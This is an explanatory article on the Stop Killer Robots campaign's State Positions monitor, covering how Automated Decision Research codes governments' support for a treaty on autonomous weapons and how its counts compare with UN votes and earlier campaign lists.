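# The State Positions Monitor on Autonomous Weapons by Automated Decision Research

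## What is the State Positions monitor, and why was it set up?

The State Positions monitor is an online, country-by-country record of what governments have said about new international law on autonomous weapons. Automated Decision Research (ADR), the monitoring and research team of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, maintains it. Stop Killer Robots is a coalition of more than 300 non-governmental organisations that wants a treaty to prohibit and regulate these weapons, so the group recording the positions also favours one of them. ADR's researchers try to determine whether each state's government supports a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems. A state that has neither supported nor opposed one is undeclared. In August 2026, the campaign reported 130 supporting states in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026).

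### The weapons and the proposed treaty

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention once someone has activated it. States still disagree about the exact definition, but Blanchard and Goussac's *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, uses nearly the same wording, as does the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The person who activates the weapon does not choose the particular target and, according to the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), will probably not know who or what it will strike, or when and where.

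Some weapons of this kind are already in service. In a report carried by The Irish Times (2026), Reuters gave the example of anti-missile systems on warships and said there was no known use of fully autonomous weapons against human targets. Much other military technology falls outside the definition. In Stop Killer Robots' *2023 Automated Decision Research year in summary*, ADR's staff found no verified use of autonomous weapons by Israel in Gaza, although Israel was using the Gospel, software that recommends targets to people, and had asked for Switchblade loitering munitions, whose operators must confirm the target.

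A legally binding instrument is a treaty, or a protocol to an existing treaty, that obliges the states that join it. When Amandeep Singh Gill of India chaired the diplomatic talks in Geneva, he sorted governments' proposals into a binding instrument, something short of a treaty, such as a political declaration, and a clarification of existing law. Russia and the United States, among others, oppose a new binding instrument, arguing that existing law is enough. A government can therefore worry about autonomous weapons, and even endorse a declaration about them, without meeting ADR's definition of a supporter.

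Most current treaty proposals follow a two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. The ICRC's version would prohibit weapons with unpredictable effects and weapons that target people directly. It would regulate all others by limiting the types of target and the area, duration, situations and scale of use. The ICRC says explicitly that it does not want to ban all autonomous weapons. For example, ships could still use autonomous missile defences, within limits. Many states also want a treaty to require meaningful human control, a standard for how far people must be involved in the use of force. However, a state can support the two-tier approach without supporting a treaty, because, as Blanchard and Goussac point out, the same structure would suit a document that merely describes existing law.

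### Where states speak

Governments have discussed the subject mainly in two places. The older is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty that opened for signature in 1981. Its protocols deal with particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) lists 128 states that have joined, called High Contracting Parties, in *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*. CCW experts first met on autonomous weapons in 2014, and in 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The group agreed on 11 guiding principles in 2019. Since 2024 it has worked through a "rolling text", its chair's successive drafts of the elements of a possible instrument.

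CCW parties decide by consensus. Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* explains that, in practice, this lets a few states, or even one, block what the majority wants.

The UN General Assembly votes instead. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, considers resolutions before the full Assembly does. Autonomous weapons became a major topic there in 2022, when Austria led a joint statement by 70 states. The first resolution followed in 2023 and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. Delegates in New York can also raise matters that the GGE leaves aside, such as human rights law, unintended escalation and the spread of the weapons. No single state can block a resolution, but a resolution does not create a treaty. The one that Stop Killer Robots welcomed in 2025 called on the CCW parties to finish their set of elements "with a view to future negotiation", which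 left the next step to the talks in Geneva.

Membership differs too. Indonesia, Iran, Kenya and Ethiopia are outside the CCW, and Egypt and Nigeria signed it decades ago but never ratified it. Anyone who followed only the CCW talks in Geneva could miss the views of many governments.

### Why count, if one state can say no?

The CCW parties hold a review conference about every five years, and the sixth, in December 2021, was supposed to decide whether to begin negotiations on autonomous weapons. That autumn the GGE's chair, Ambassador Pecsteen of Belgium, had proposed a draft report that separated unacceptable systems from those needing regulation, along with a mandate for 2022 to "negotiate an instrument". Stop Killer Robots' *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* reports that a small group of states, including the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Russia, used the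 consensus rule to remove all of this on the last day of the GGE session. Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that governments at the review conference failed on 17 December to agree to begin negotiations. They gave the GGE ten more days of meetings and a mandate, quoted on a UNODA page, to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures".

Sources differed on how many states had wanted more than that. Human Rights Watch (2021), writing before the conference, reported that most CCW parties were calling for a legally binding instrument. The Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 68 states in *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails*. The Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* said that many of the 125 parties at the time, "such as Austria and New Zealand", were calling for a total ban. But the campaign said the same two governments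 were calling for new law to regulate autonomous weapons, which is different from a total ban.

This confusion is a large part of the reason for keeping a systematic record. A text adopted by consensus doesn't show how many states wanted something stronger. The 2021 mandate would have read the same with one objector or with fifty. A count that states its question and cites a source for each country at least shows how large a majority was blocked under the consensus rule, and which states opposed it.

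The monitor is most useful where the number of supporting states can affect the outcome, though it cannot lift the veto. Under Article 8 of the CCW, as the campaign reads it, a state or group of states can propose a new protocol in writing, and if a majority of the parties (65 or more) agree, a negotiating conference open to all states must follow. Human Rights Watch (2022) preferred that governments negotiate outside the CCW, either independently of the UN, as they did for the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, or in the General Assembly, as they did for the treaty banning nuclear weapons. A government thinking of joining such a process will want to know how many others might join. ADR's total is only a rough guide to whether the Article 8 threshold could be met, since it includes states that are not CCW parties. On any of these routes, Russia and the United States could stay out,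 in which case the treaty would not bind them.

On 5 October 2023 (UNODA, *United Nations Secretary-General and the President of the International Committee*, 2023), António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC, jointly called on states to finish negotiating a legally binding instrument by 2026. Their text, the ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General*, is a two-tier proposal to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict and to restrict where, when and against what the others may operate. ADR also took part in the debate it was recording. In a post that day, which Stop Killer Robots (2023) republished, it blamed a small number of states for blocking progress and encouraged governments to vote for the resolution then before the General Assembly.

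Guterres and Spoljaric repeated the ICRC appeal in August 2026, three months before the Seventh Review Conference. Løvold (2026) reported from Geneva, in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, that the conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

### The earlier lists and their different question

Well before ADR existed, campaigners were counting the governments that supported a ban on fully autonomous weapons, which is a different measure from the monitor's. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots called for a pre-emptive and comprehensive ban on developing, producing and using these weapons at its launch in London in April 2013, according to Mines Action Canada's *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013). The April 2018 edition of Stop Killer Robots' *Country Views on Killer Robots* listed 26 countries that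 supported the ban, the November 2018 edition listed 28, and the October 2019 edition listed 30.

The number of countries calling for a ban was still 30 on 11 March 2020, when Stop Killer Robots issued *Country Views on Killer Robots* (2020). This edition dates each country's call, from Pakistan's on 30 May 2013 to Namibia's on 24 October 2019. Ten countries joined the list in 2016 and only two in 2019, so it had nearly stopped growing. China is listed with an asterisk because it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons but not their development or production.

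The same sheet names eight states firmly opposed to negotiating a new treaty: Australia, France, Israel, South Korea, Russia, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. The test has changed between the two lists. To count as a supporter a state had to want a ban, while to count as an opponent it had to reject a treaty. A government that wanted a treaty with some prohibitions and some regulations, but no general ban, belonged on neither list. Of the 96 countries that the campaign recorded as having spoken on the subject, 59 were on neither. (Namibia, oddly, is among the thirty but missing from the 96.)

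In March 2018 the Non-Aligned Movement submitted a working paper calling for a legally binding instrument with "prohibitions and regulations" on these weapons. The campaign mentioned the paper and the movement's 125 members below its list, but did not add those members to the thirty on it. It encouraged them to make their own national statements.

In August 2020 Human Rights Watch published a fuller survey, a 55-page review of 97 countries. The review was hardly independent of the campaign, since Mary Wareham, who directed the organisation's advocacy on arms, also coordinated the campaign, and both listed the same thirty countries as calling for a ban. The review adds a paragraph or so on each country, which shows that some governments' positions were hard to classify as for or against a ban. Belgium's parliament had endorsed a ban on using lethal autonomous weapons, but Belgian officials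 had not explicitly proposed new international law. Canada's prime minister had told his foreign minister to advance efforts towards a ban, but Canadian officials had not supported negotiating a treaty. Croatia seriously doubted that existing law was adequate but had not called for a ban treaty. Bolivia, however, was counted among the thirty because of its only comment on the subject, made in 2015.

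In its press release for the review, Human Rights Watch wrote that most of the 97 countries wanted a new treaty to keep force under human control, but only 30 had explicitly asked for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The same organisation, using the same statements, therefore found 30 countries when it counted calls for a ban and at least 49 when it counted support for a treaty.

ADR's monitor uses the broader question. The campaign's goal had also changed, from a comprehensive ban to a treaty that would "prohibit and regulate". The Lieber Institute's *The Future of Warfare* (2025) names three camps: traditionalists, who rely on existing law; prohibitionists, who want a ban; and dualists, who want a treaty that bans some uses and regulates others. ADR's question covers dualists as well as the prohibitionists that the 2020 list was meant to identify.

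The increase from 30 states in 2020 to 130 in 2026 overstates the growth in support, because the first figure counted states that wanted a ban and the second counts states that want a treaty. Some of the increase may well be real, since governments kept making new statements, but some states already wanted a treaty in 2020 without wanting a ban, and they were not counted. The two lists of opponents are easier to compare because both concern a treaty, although the 2020 list referred to "fully autonomous weapons".

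The broader question can also oversimplify states' positions. Blanchard and Goussac interviewed state representatives from every UN regional group in confidence and found that governments were weighing considerations they rarely voice in the multilateral debate. The public argument can therefore misleadingly look like a simple choice between negotiating a binding instrument and not negotiating one, which is the choice ADR uses to sort states.

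### From a list to a database

Stop Killer Robots created Automated Decision Research (ADR) in 2021 and launched it in 2022, according to the campaign's page about the team. Gugu Dube, one of ADR's researchers, joined in its first year. She had earlier worked to win African states' support for the Arms Trade Treaty and the Convention on Cluster Munitions, according to her entry in the campaign's *Our team*. The website launched in September 2022 with the state positions tracker, and Stop Killer Robots' *Our Top 5 moments of 2022* lists the launch among the campaign's highlights.

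By the end of 2023 the monitor had 173 state profiles, compared with the 97 countries covered in the Human Rights Watch review, and ADR said it would add more in January. Its small team was updating the profiles with votes on the new General Assembly resolution and official statements from the First Committee, the CCW and other international meetings. ADR also runs a separate monitor of weapons systems with autonomous features, which then covered 25 systems, and publishes papers on subjects such as human control.

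The campaign soon began using the profiles as its reference on state positions. When Stop Killer Robots (2024) summarised the views that governments had sent to the UN Secretary-General, it warned that short summaries could not capture every nuance and that translation might have introduced small errors. It advised readers in doubt about a state's position to check that state's page on the monitor. By April 2025 the tally covered 195 countries, according to *The Political Landscape* (2025), a guide to national positions that took its figures from ADR.

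## How does the monitor decide what a country's position is?

ADR's researchers build each state's profile from its votes in the First Committee and its official statements there, at CCW meetings and in other international forums, according to the 2023 summary that Stop Killer Robots republished.

ADR then places the state in one of three categories: it supports a legally binding instrument, it does not support one, or it is undeclared. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) uses all three for the 26 countries that spoke most often at the GGE's March 2026 session: 13 had expressed support for a legal instrument, 8 did not support one and 5 had not declared a position.

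The difficult step is assigning a statement to a category. Suppose a delegate tells the First Committee that machines must never decide who lives and who dies, and that the world needs clear rules. Neither the 2023 summary nor the September 2026 count gives a rule for deciding whether that counts as support for a treaty. ADR does not explain in either how explicit a statement has to be, how long it stays valid, or which of two conflicting statements takes precedence.

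A country's votes are not enough to establish its position on a treaty. The 2023 General Assembly resolution, for example, did not commit any state to one. The Future of Life Institute's *A Diplomat's Guide to Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024), which favours a treaty and refers readers to the monitor for current positions, names the five states that voted against the resolution (Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia). It also lists ten states that oppose new law (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, Israel, India, South Korea, Japan, Australia, Poland and Estonia). Only India and Russia are on both lists. Treating a vote against the resolution as opposition to new law would therefore miss eight of the ten opponents and add Belarus, Mali and Niger, which the guide does not list as opponents.

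### The replies to the Secretary-General

ADR's judgement is easiest to see in Automated Decision Research's *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024), which it published that August. The Secretary-General had received 91 replies to the request in the 2023 resolution. ADR counted 58 from states, groups of states and international organisations, and tallied what they wanted:

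| Content of the submission | Submissions out of 58 |
|---|---|
| Clear support for negotiating a legally binding instrument | 35 |
| Support for some form of prohibitions or regulations | 47 |
| Support for a standard of human control | 36 |
| The CCW as the preferable or appropriate forum | 27 |
| The need to prohibit systems designed or used to target people | 12 |

These are numbers of submissions, and only 49 of the 58 came from individual states. One sentence in the overview wrongly attributes all 58 to individual states. Stop Killer Robots' announcement, *New publication summarises State submissions to the UN Secretary-General's report* (2024), describes the submissions correctly.

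The slip makes little difference, because the share in favour of a binding instrument is about 60 per cent either way. A count of ADR's summaries gives 30 individual states that back a binding instrument, 8 that do not support one, 7 that have not declared themselves and 4 whose summaries never state a position on the question. Five group texts also call for a binding instrument, which would account for the total of 35.

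Double counting is a bigger problem for anyone who treats the 35 submissions as 35 countries. Costa Rica was involved in four of them. It sent its own, hosted the Latin American and Caribbean conference whose communiqué is another, belongs to the Ibero-American group that sent a third, and helped write the draft CCW protocol that is the fourth.

Some of the other tallies depend on how generously one reads governments' statements. South Korea told the Secretary-General that states should prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law. That could be counted as support for "some form of prohibitions", but South Korea opposes a treaty. Support for human control is even harder to tally because governments use different words for it. In Stop Killer Robots' *Convergences in state positions on human control*, ADR argued that governments share much common ground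 when they use phrases such as "meaningful", "sufficient" and "appropriate" control. ADR may well be right, but a tally built on this reading includes its interpretation as well as the governments' statements. The United States, for example, told the Secretary-General that a focus on "control" would obscure the real challenges.

ADR disclosed that it had left out Lebanon's reply because it arrived late and without a translation, and Kazakhstan's because it concerned a different resolution, though the UN library had filed it under this one.

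### Four countries, four phrases

Most of the country summaries begin with a line on the treaty question. The wording varies, as four of them show.

| State | ADR's wording on a binding instrument | What the government told the Secretary-General |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | "supports" | It will promote negotiations on an instrument with prohibitions and regulations |
| Australia | "does not currently support" | States should agree on how existing law applies before they pursue a new instrument |
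| Canada | "has not yet declared support" | A binding instrument is one option, but it is unclear what gaps it would fill |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | "has not yet declared its position" | Countries should cooperate on clear "standards and regulations" |

Austria is easier to classify than Australia or Canada, whose positions are much closer to each other than their labels suggest. Both governments doubted that the case for new law had been made. ADR may have treated Australia as a non-supporter and Canada as undecided because Australia also opposed a parallel process for negotiating binding rules, while Canada at least named a treaty among the options.

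Canada and Bosnia and Herzegovina would both be undeclared under the monitor's three categories. But ADR used one phrase for Canada, Finland and Greece, and another for Bosnia and Herzegovina, Italy, Serbia and Sweden. ADR does not explain the difference, which may only reflect the habits of two drafters. The word "yet" is more of a problem, because it suggests that a government that has not backed a treaty is on its way to doing so, and nothing in Canada's reply indicates that.

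ADR was cautious about counting these replies as support for a treaty. It recorded Serbia as undeclared, even though Serbia wrote that autonomous weapons "should be prohibited", or their production restricted and their use monitored. Finland backed negotiations on an instrument that could be politically or legally binding, and ADR did not count that as support either. In ADR's summary, Switzerland calls for an "international instrument" but does not specify that it should be binding. The entries for Switzerland, China, France and Singapore have no line on the treaty question.

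The label "supports" covers states that want quite different things. Fiji wanted negotiations to start immediately and stressed the need for discussions in the General Assembly. Germany and the Netherlands wanted a CCW protocol, which any state can block. Norway also wanted a CCW protocol, but one that would clarify how existing law applies. Blanchard and Goussac distinguish the process by which states make policy, including the choice of forum, from its output, such as a treaty or a declaration. ADR's category records only the output a state prefers.

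ADR's advice to check doubtful cases on the monitor is sensible, since the short summaries lose nuance and the monitor draws on more than one document. But the same team decides what goes into both, so the monitor is not an independent check on the summaries.

### China

China is the hardest country to classify. The 2020 lists counted it, with a caveat, as a supporter of a ban because of a call it had made in April 2018. Human Rights Watch noted that China had not explicitly repeated that call. Chinese diplomats have since supported negotiating a binding instrument "if and when conditions are ripe". The Future of Life Institute quotes this condition in the same entry that labels China a supporter.

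Gerald Mako's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (Lieber Institute, 2026) takes this to mean that states must first agree on definitions and scope. China repeated the condition in the First Committee in October 2025, then abstained on that year's resolution.

The ban China has in mind is also very narrow. It would cover only "unacceptable" systems, which China defined in a 2022 working paper by five traits: they are lethal, are so autonomous that nobody can intervene, cannot be shut down, have indiscriminate effects, and evolve in ways that people do not control. Mako reads the five as cumulative, so a weapon with only four of them would not be banned. It is hard to see why any army would want a weapon with all five. For some other systems, China (2022) proposed that countries decide on their own measures "based on their own national situation".

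According to ADR's 2024 summary of China's reply, China proposed to prohibit "unacceptable" weapons, on the model of the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, and to conclude a legal instrument on "acceptable" ones. The second proposal fits poorly with a working paper that left measures to individual countries. China's position may have changed, or the summary may be wrong, since the submission ADR linked to is in Chinese and may have been mistranslated.

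The United States told the Secretary-General that it did not "believe the time is right" to negotiate a new legal instrument. China did not want to negotiate yet either, but the Future of Life Institute's guide lists China as a supporter and the United States as an opponent. The two do differ, because China accepts a treaty as an eventual goal and the United States does not. But on whether to start negotiating today, China is closer to the United States than to Austria. The label "supports" is therefore defensible for China only if readers also see China's condition.

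### When a group speaks

Many governments address autonomous weapons mainly through groups such as the African Group, the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) or the Non-Aligned Movement. It is unclear whether a group statement commits every member. Joining one may be the most practical way for a small foreign ministry without a disarmament specialist to take a position, but another member may simply not have objected to the text.

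ADR at least sometimes accepts group statements as evidence of a country's position. Its September 2026 count of states willing to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text included countries that had expressed this willingness "through individual or group statements". One of the statements ADR cited was from the African Group of CCW parties, which also highlighted its support for a binding instrument.

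The monitor cannot treat every group statement this way. India belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement, which has repeatedly called for a treaty, but ADR recorded in 2024 that India did not support one. The European Union told the Secretary-General that it backed the two-tier approach, but its members disagree about a treaty: ADR described Austria as a supporter and Italy and Sweden as undeclared, while the Future of Life Institute listed Estonia and Poland as opponents. Mali and Niger are harder to classify. Both belong to the African Group, which wants negotiations "at the earliest", but both voted against the 2023 resolution, which only asked for views. Those votes don't establish that either government opposes a treaty, but they are a reason to look for a national statement before counting either as a supporter.

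*A Compilation of Materials Apparently Reflective of States' Views* (2020), by Harvard Law School's Program on International Law and Armed Conflict (HLS PILAC), dealt with the problem by grading the evidence. It lists European Union statements under Albania because Albania, though not a member, had expressly aligned itself with each of them. For Angola, HLS PILAC had only statements by the African Group and the Non-Aligned Movement, and wrote that Angola's views "may be reflected" there. Readers can tell from this wording that the evidence for Angola is weaker, which they could not tell from a single label of "supports".

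### When a government changes its mind

Countries' positions change over time. In 2020 the campaign listed France and Turkey among the states firmly opposed to negotiating a treaty. Four years later the Future of Life Institute listed France as undeclared and Turkey as a supporter. For Turkey, it quotes a 2022 statement that autonomous weapons without meaningful human control are "undesirable" and in conflict with humanitarian law. The quoted passage does not mention a treaty, so it would not show on its own that Turkey had changed sides, though there may be better evidence elsewhere.

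When a government's support for a treaty weakens, the change is harder to detect, because the government has little reason to announce it and can just stop mentioning the subject. Changes of government also make positions hard to track. The Future of Life Institute's evidence for Germany, for example, was the 2021 agreement of a coalition that collapsed in November 2024.

Automated Decision Research wrote in September 2026 that 130 states had expressed general support "since our monitoring began". Read literally, that includes any state that once supported a treaty but no longer does. It is unclear from the wording whether ADR would remove such a state from the total, or whether any state has withdrawn its support.

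The count of states willing to negotiate on the GGE's text is cumulative in practice. Forty-two countries joined a statement in September 2025, and 44 joined a working paper that November. ADR counted 46 countries across the two, so two of the original 42 stayed in the count without joining the paper. ADR then added 26 new countries in March 2026 and four in September, and removed none, bringing the total to 76. Keeping those two was reasonable, because missing a working paper doesn't prove that a state changed its position, but a total that adds every new supporter and treats silence as continued support will tend to rise.

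### Can a campaign code neutrally?

A sceptic could reasonably expect ADR to resolve doubtful cases in the treaty's favour, perhaps without noticing, because a larger number of supporters helps the campaign it belongs to. In its August 2026 briefing, Stop Killer Robots (2026) urged governments to back a mandate to negotiate a CCW protocol and linked to the monitor. ADR also includes some advocacy in its own reporting. In the introduction to the 2024 overview, a few paragraphs after the tallies, it describes the Secretary-General's expected call for a treaty and hopes that "states heed this urgent call".

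Anyone can check ADR's work, because the statements and votes are public and the overview links to most of the submissions it summarises. ADR also records the opponents and reports their arguments, including Israel's view that autonomous weapons can help to uphold humanitarian law and the United Kingdom's view that existing law has no gap. Diplomats can complain if they find a country in the wrong category. The 2024 overview also allows a test of ADR's judgement, because the replies from Serbia, Finland and Switzerland were borderline, and ADR did not count these countries as supporters.

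That is good evidence against crude inflation, but it doesn't show that ADR treats similar cases alike across nearly 200 countries. Showing that would require a written rule and, ideally, a second person coding the same statements independently. The same criticism would apply to a neutral institute that published only its labels.

*Because We Take Our Values to War*, by the legal scholar Rangita de Silva de Alwis (2026), analyses the submissions that states sent to the Secretary-General in 2024. Her research assistant, Sienna Colbert, developed a coding matrix to evaluate each state's position in several categories. Unlike the monitor, this method lets a government score differently on different questions, and it uses a fixed set of documents, so coders don't have to weigh old statements against new ones. But it covers fewer countries, because most governments sent no submission. De Silva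 de Alwis also has her own views on the subject. She argues that autonomous weapons should have to be free of algorithmic bias as well as comply with the laws of war, and that AI belongs in conflict resolution rather than conflict. A matrix helps limit the influence of coders' views only to the extent that others can see and apply it.

The Harvard researchers at HLS PILAC were the most cautious. They published their sources, their search terms and the date they stopped searching, in early September 2020. They included a statement only if the speaker at least appeared able to express views attributable to the state. They said so when they found nothing, as for Andorra. They declined to assess whether any statement had legal weight for the state concerned, and did not sort countries into supporters and opponents. The United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), the Secretary-General's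 report on the same submissions that ADR tallied, is similarly careful and summarises the states' submissions "without prejudice to their individual positions".

The Harvard team used the campaign's 2018 list and the Human Rights Watch review to find statements it might have missed, so it evidently considered campaigners' records a useful guide to the documents, whatever one makes of their conclusions. Its own compilation avoids most of the coding problems described here because it does very little coding. A diplomat who wants to know how many governments would back a treaty would have to read and sort the statements, and the collection ends in 2020.

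## How many states support a treaty, and what do the different counts mean?

On 4 September 2026, Automated Decision Research (ADR) reported that 130 states, about two-thirds of the world's countries, had supported a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons. The same autumn, ADR and Stop Killer Robots also published figures of 76, 98 and 163 states, and readers could mistake any of these for the number that want a treaty.

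### The monitor's totals

In April 2025, 129 of 195 countries favoured a binding instrument, 12 opposed one and 54 were undecided, according to *The Political Landscape*, which took its figures from ADR. Fleck (2026), in *Twelve Countries Say No to Banning Autonomous Weapons*, also used ADR's data but gave 127, 12 and 53, which add up to only 192 countries. Fleck does not explain the difference. Neither total matches the UN's 193 member states.

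Support may not have dipped. Fleck, a data journalist, wrote her text for Statista's "Chart of the Day", and a blog republished it in January 2026. The latest General Assembly vote she mentions is from 2024, although states voted again in late 2025. Her figures may therefore be older than the republication date suggests, possibly older than the April ones. If they are newer than the April figures, ADR must have removed or reclassified at least two supporters, which would mean its total can fall.

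Either way, the total grew by only one between April 2025 and August 2026, while the number of states ready to negotiate on a particular text rose from 42 to more than 70 in under a year.

The supporters include most of Africa and Latin America, as Fleck notes. Many of these governments took their positions together, and *The Political Landscape* lists several of their joint declarations. The 54-member African Group called for urgent negotiations in 2018. More than 30 countries met in Costa Rica in February 2023 and adopted the Belén Communiqué, which called for a binding instrument. The Caribbean Community issued a similar declaration that September, as did West African states in Freetown in April 2024. A few regional meetings may therefore account for a large part of the 130, depending on how ADR treats members that have said little on their own.

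### The twelve opponents

*The Political Landscape* and Fleck name the same twelve opponents: Australia, Belarus, Estonia, India, Israel, Japan, North Korea, Poland, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Six of the twelve states that ADR lists as not supporting a treaty were already among the eight opponents on the campaign's 2020 list. Belarus, Estonia, India, Japan, North Korea and Poland are new, and France and Turkey are no longer included. This doesn't show that opposition has hardened, because the 2020 list was for states "firmly opposed" to negotiating a treaty, whereas ADR's category requires only that a state not support one. ADR also covers about twice as many countries.

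The label "opponent" therefore fits some of the twelve states better than others. Russia has rejected both a treaty and any moratorium on developing the weapons. India has called a binding instrument "premature" and worries that it would widen the technology gap between states. Israel sees "operational advantages" in the weapons and considers existing humanitarian law adequate. Australia's objection is milder and mostly concerns timing.

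Twelve countries are about 6 per cent of the total, but they include the states that matter most when decisions require consensus. Human Rights Watch's press release *UN* (2025) names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the powers that have repeatedly blocked proposals to negotiate in Geneva.

### Four figures for support

| States | Date | What the states did |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | September 2026 | Expressed general support for a binding instrument at some point since ADR began monitoring |
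| 76 | September 2026 | Declared themselves ready to negotiate an instrument on the basis of the GGE's text |
| 98 | November 2026 | Supported a binding instrument at the CCW Review Conference, by the campaign's count at the halfway point |
| 163 | Autumn 2026 | Voted for that year's resolution on autonomous weapons in the First Committee |

Of the 76 states, 46 joined in 2025, 26 in March 2026 and 4 in September 2026. Brazil declared on behalf of the original 42 that they were ready to begin negotiations within the CCW. Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025) reports that Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria joined them in November. The four states added in September 2026 signed Brazil's updated statement at the GGE's final session.

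Seventy of the 76 states are High Contracting Parties to the CCW, about 55 per cent of its 128. Stop Killer Robots had counted 66 parties in August, so the four states added since then all appear to be parties. Nigeria is one of the six states that are not.

Some of the 76 states have not explicitly supported a legal instrument, according to ADR's post, so the 76 are not a subset of the 130. The post does not give their number. A government could sign Brazil's statement and still hope for a political declaration, because the statement refers only to "an instrument" and the GGE's mandate was to draft elements of one "without prejudging its nature".

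The 76 states still go further than general supporters in one respect, because they have accepted a draft and said they are ready to start. They did not all accept the same draft, because the text changed between May 2025 and the end of August 2026, though ADR describes the versions as similar.

The 76 states did not agree to outvote anyone, either. Seventy parties are more than the 65 that the campaign says could force a negotiating conference under Article 8 of the CCW. But the 47 countries behind Brazil's September statement wrote that they were working "towards a consensus outcome", and some of them might well not join a conference that Russia and the United States opposed.

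### The 98 at the Review Conference

Stop Killer Robots published the next figure midway through the November conference, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Press coverage was less exact. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, put the number at around 100, and some coverage described these states as supporting a binding instrument or being open to one.

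Being open to an instrument is a much lower standard than supporting one. If the 98 include governments like Canada's, which saw a treaty as only one option, the campaign's headline overstates their commitment, and some of the 98 would not be among the monitor's 130.

The count of 98 relates to half of one five-day meeting of the CCW, a convention with 128 parties. The count of 130 comes from years of statements in several forums, including some by countries outside the CCW, so the gap does not mean that 32 governments changed their minds.

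At the previous review conference, in 2021, the campaign counted 68 states that wanted more than the mandate agreed there. The increase from 68 to 98 is probably better evidence of growing support than the increase from 30 to 130 since 2020, because the 30 had called for a ban. A looser counting standard in 2026 could still explain part of that smaller increase.

### A treaty is not a ban

Fleck writes that 127 countries "support the ban" and that twelve oppose it. ADR's question is whether states support a legally binding instrument, which under most proposals would not ban all autonomous weapons. Her wording overstates what the supporters want. It also understates how far apart the two sides are, because a reader could conclude that the United States objects only to a ban, when it also opposes a treaty that would regulate the weapons.

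The same mistake appeared in coverage of the Review Conference. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reported that nearly 100 countries had backed negotiations on "a legally binding ban".

Campaigners share the blame for this. In the headline of its May 2025 release, Human Rights Watch calls for a treaty to "ban" killer robots, but in the text it says that more than 120 countries support one that "prohibits and regulates" them. Stop Killer Robots also wants a two-tier treaty, but it invites visitors to its website to join a "global call for a treaty banning killer robots". "Killer robots" may be shorthand for the systems the campaign wants to prohibit, but few journalists will read it that way.

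ADR's total of 130 could also be confused with a similar figure reported two days later. On 6 September 2026, Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) carried an AFP report that "nearly 130 countries" had agreed on a text defining these weapons. That figure evidently refers to the CCW's 128 parties, which adopt texts by consensus and include Russia and the United States, and not to how many of them want a treaty.

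### The General Assembly votes

The largest counts come from the UN General Assembly in New York, where states vote on a resolution in the First Committee and again some weeks later in the full Assembly.

| Year | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | General Assembly (for, against, abstaining) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 |

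In 2026 the First Committee passed a fourth resolution with 163 votes in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

The number in favour changes mainly with attendance. In *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023), Stop Killer Robots celebrated the committee vote, in which 164 states were in favour. That number had fallen to 152 by the Assembly vote on 22 December, when 26 members neither voted nor abstained, according to the United Nations voting record. Among states that voted or abstained, between 90 and 93 per cent were in favour in all six votes from 2023 to 2025.

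The later resolutions, like the first, did not commit any state to a treaty. The 2024 resolution mandated talks in New York, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), and 96 states attended them in May 2025. The 2025 resolution only encouraged "further exchanges". Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) expressed disappointment, calling the text "a modest approach" that did not reflect the majority's wish to launch negotiations.

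Several of the twelve states that oppose a treaty have voted for General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons. Japan and the United States did so in 2023 (Arab News, *U.N. General Assembly adopts 1st resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2023). In the 2024 vote, only three of the twelve (Belarus, North Korea and Russia) voted no, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). Estonia, India, Israel and Poland abstained, and the United Nations record shows that Australia voted yes.

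The states voting against had changed a year later. United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists six: Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. India, which had voted no in 2023 and abstained in 2024, did neither in 2025. India's voting became less hostile and the United States' more so, yet both stayed on the Monitor's list of treaty opponents, which is reasonable if neither changed its view of a treaty.

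Some states that want a treaty did not vote for the resolutions. Fiji abstained in the 2024 Assembly vote, though it urged the Secretary-General that same year to start negotiations immediately. China and Turkey, which the Future of Life Institute's guide lists as supporters of a treaty, abstained in both 2024 and 2025. At least 34 of the 164 states that voted for the 2025 resolution are not among the 130 that ADR counts as treaty supporters.

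### Who does the talking

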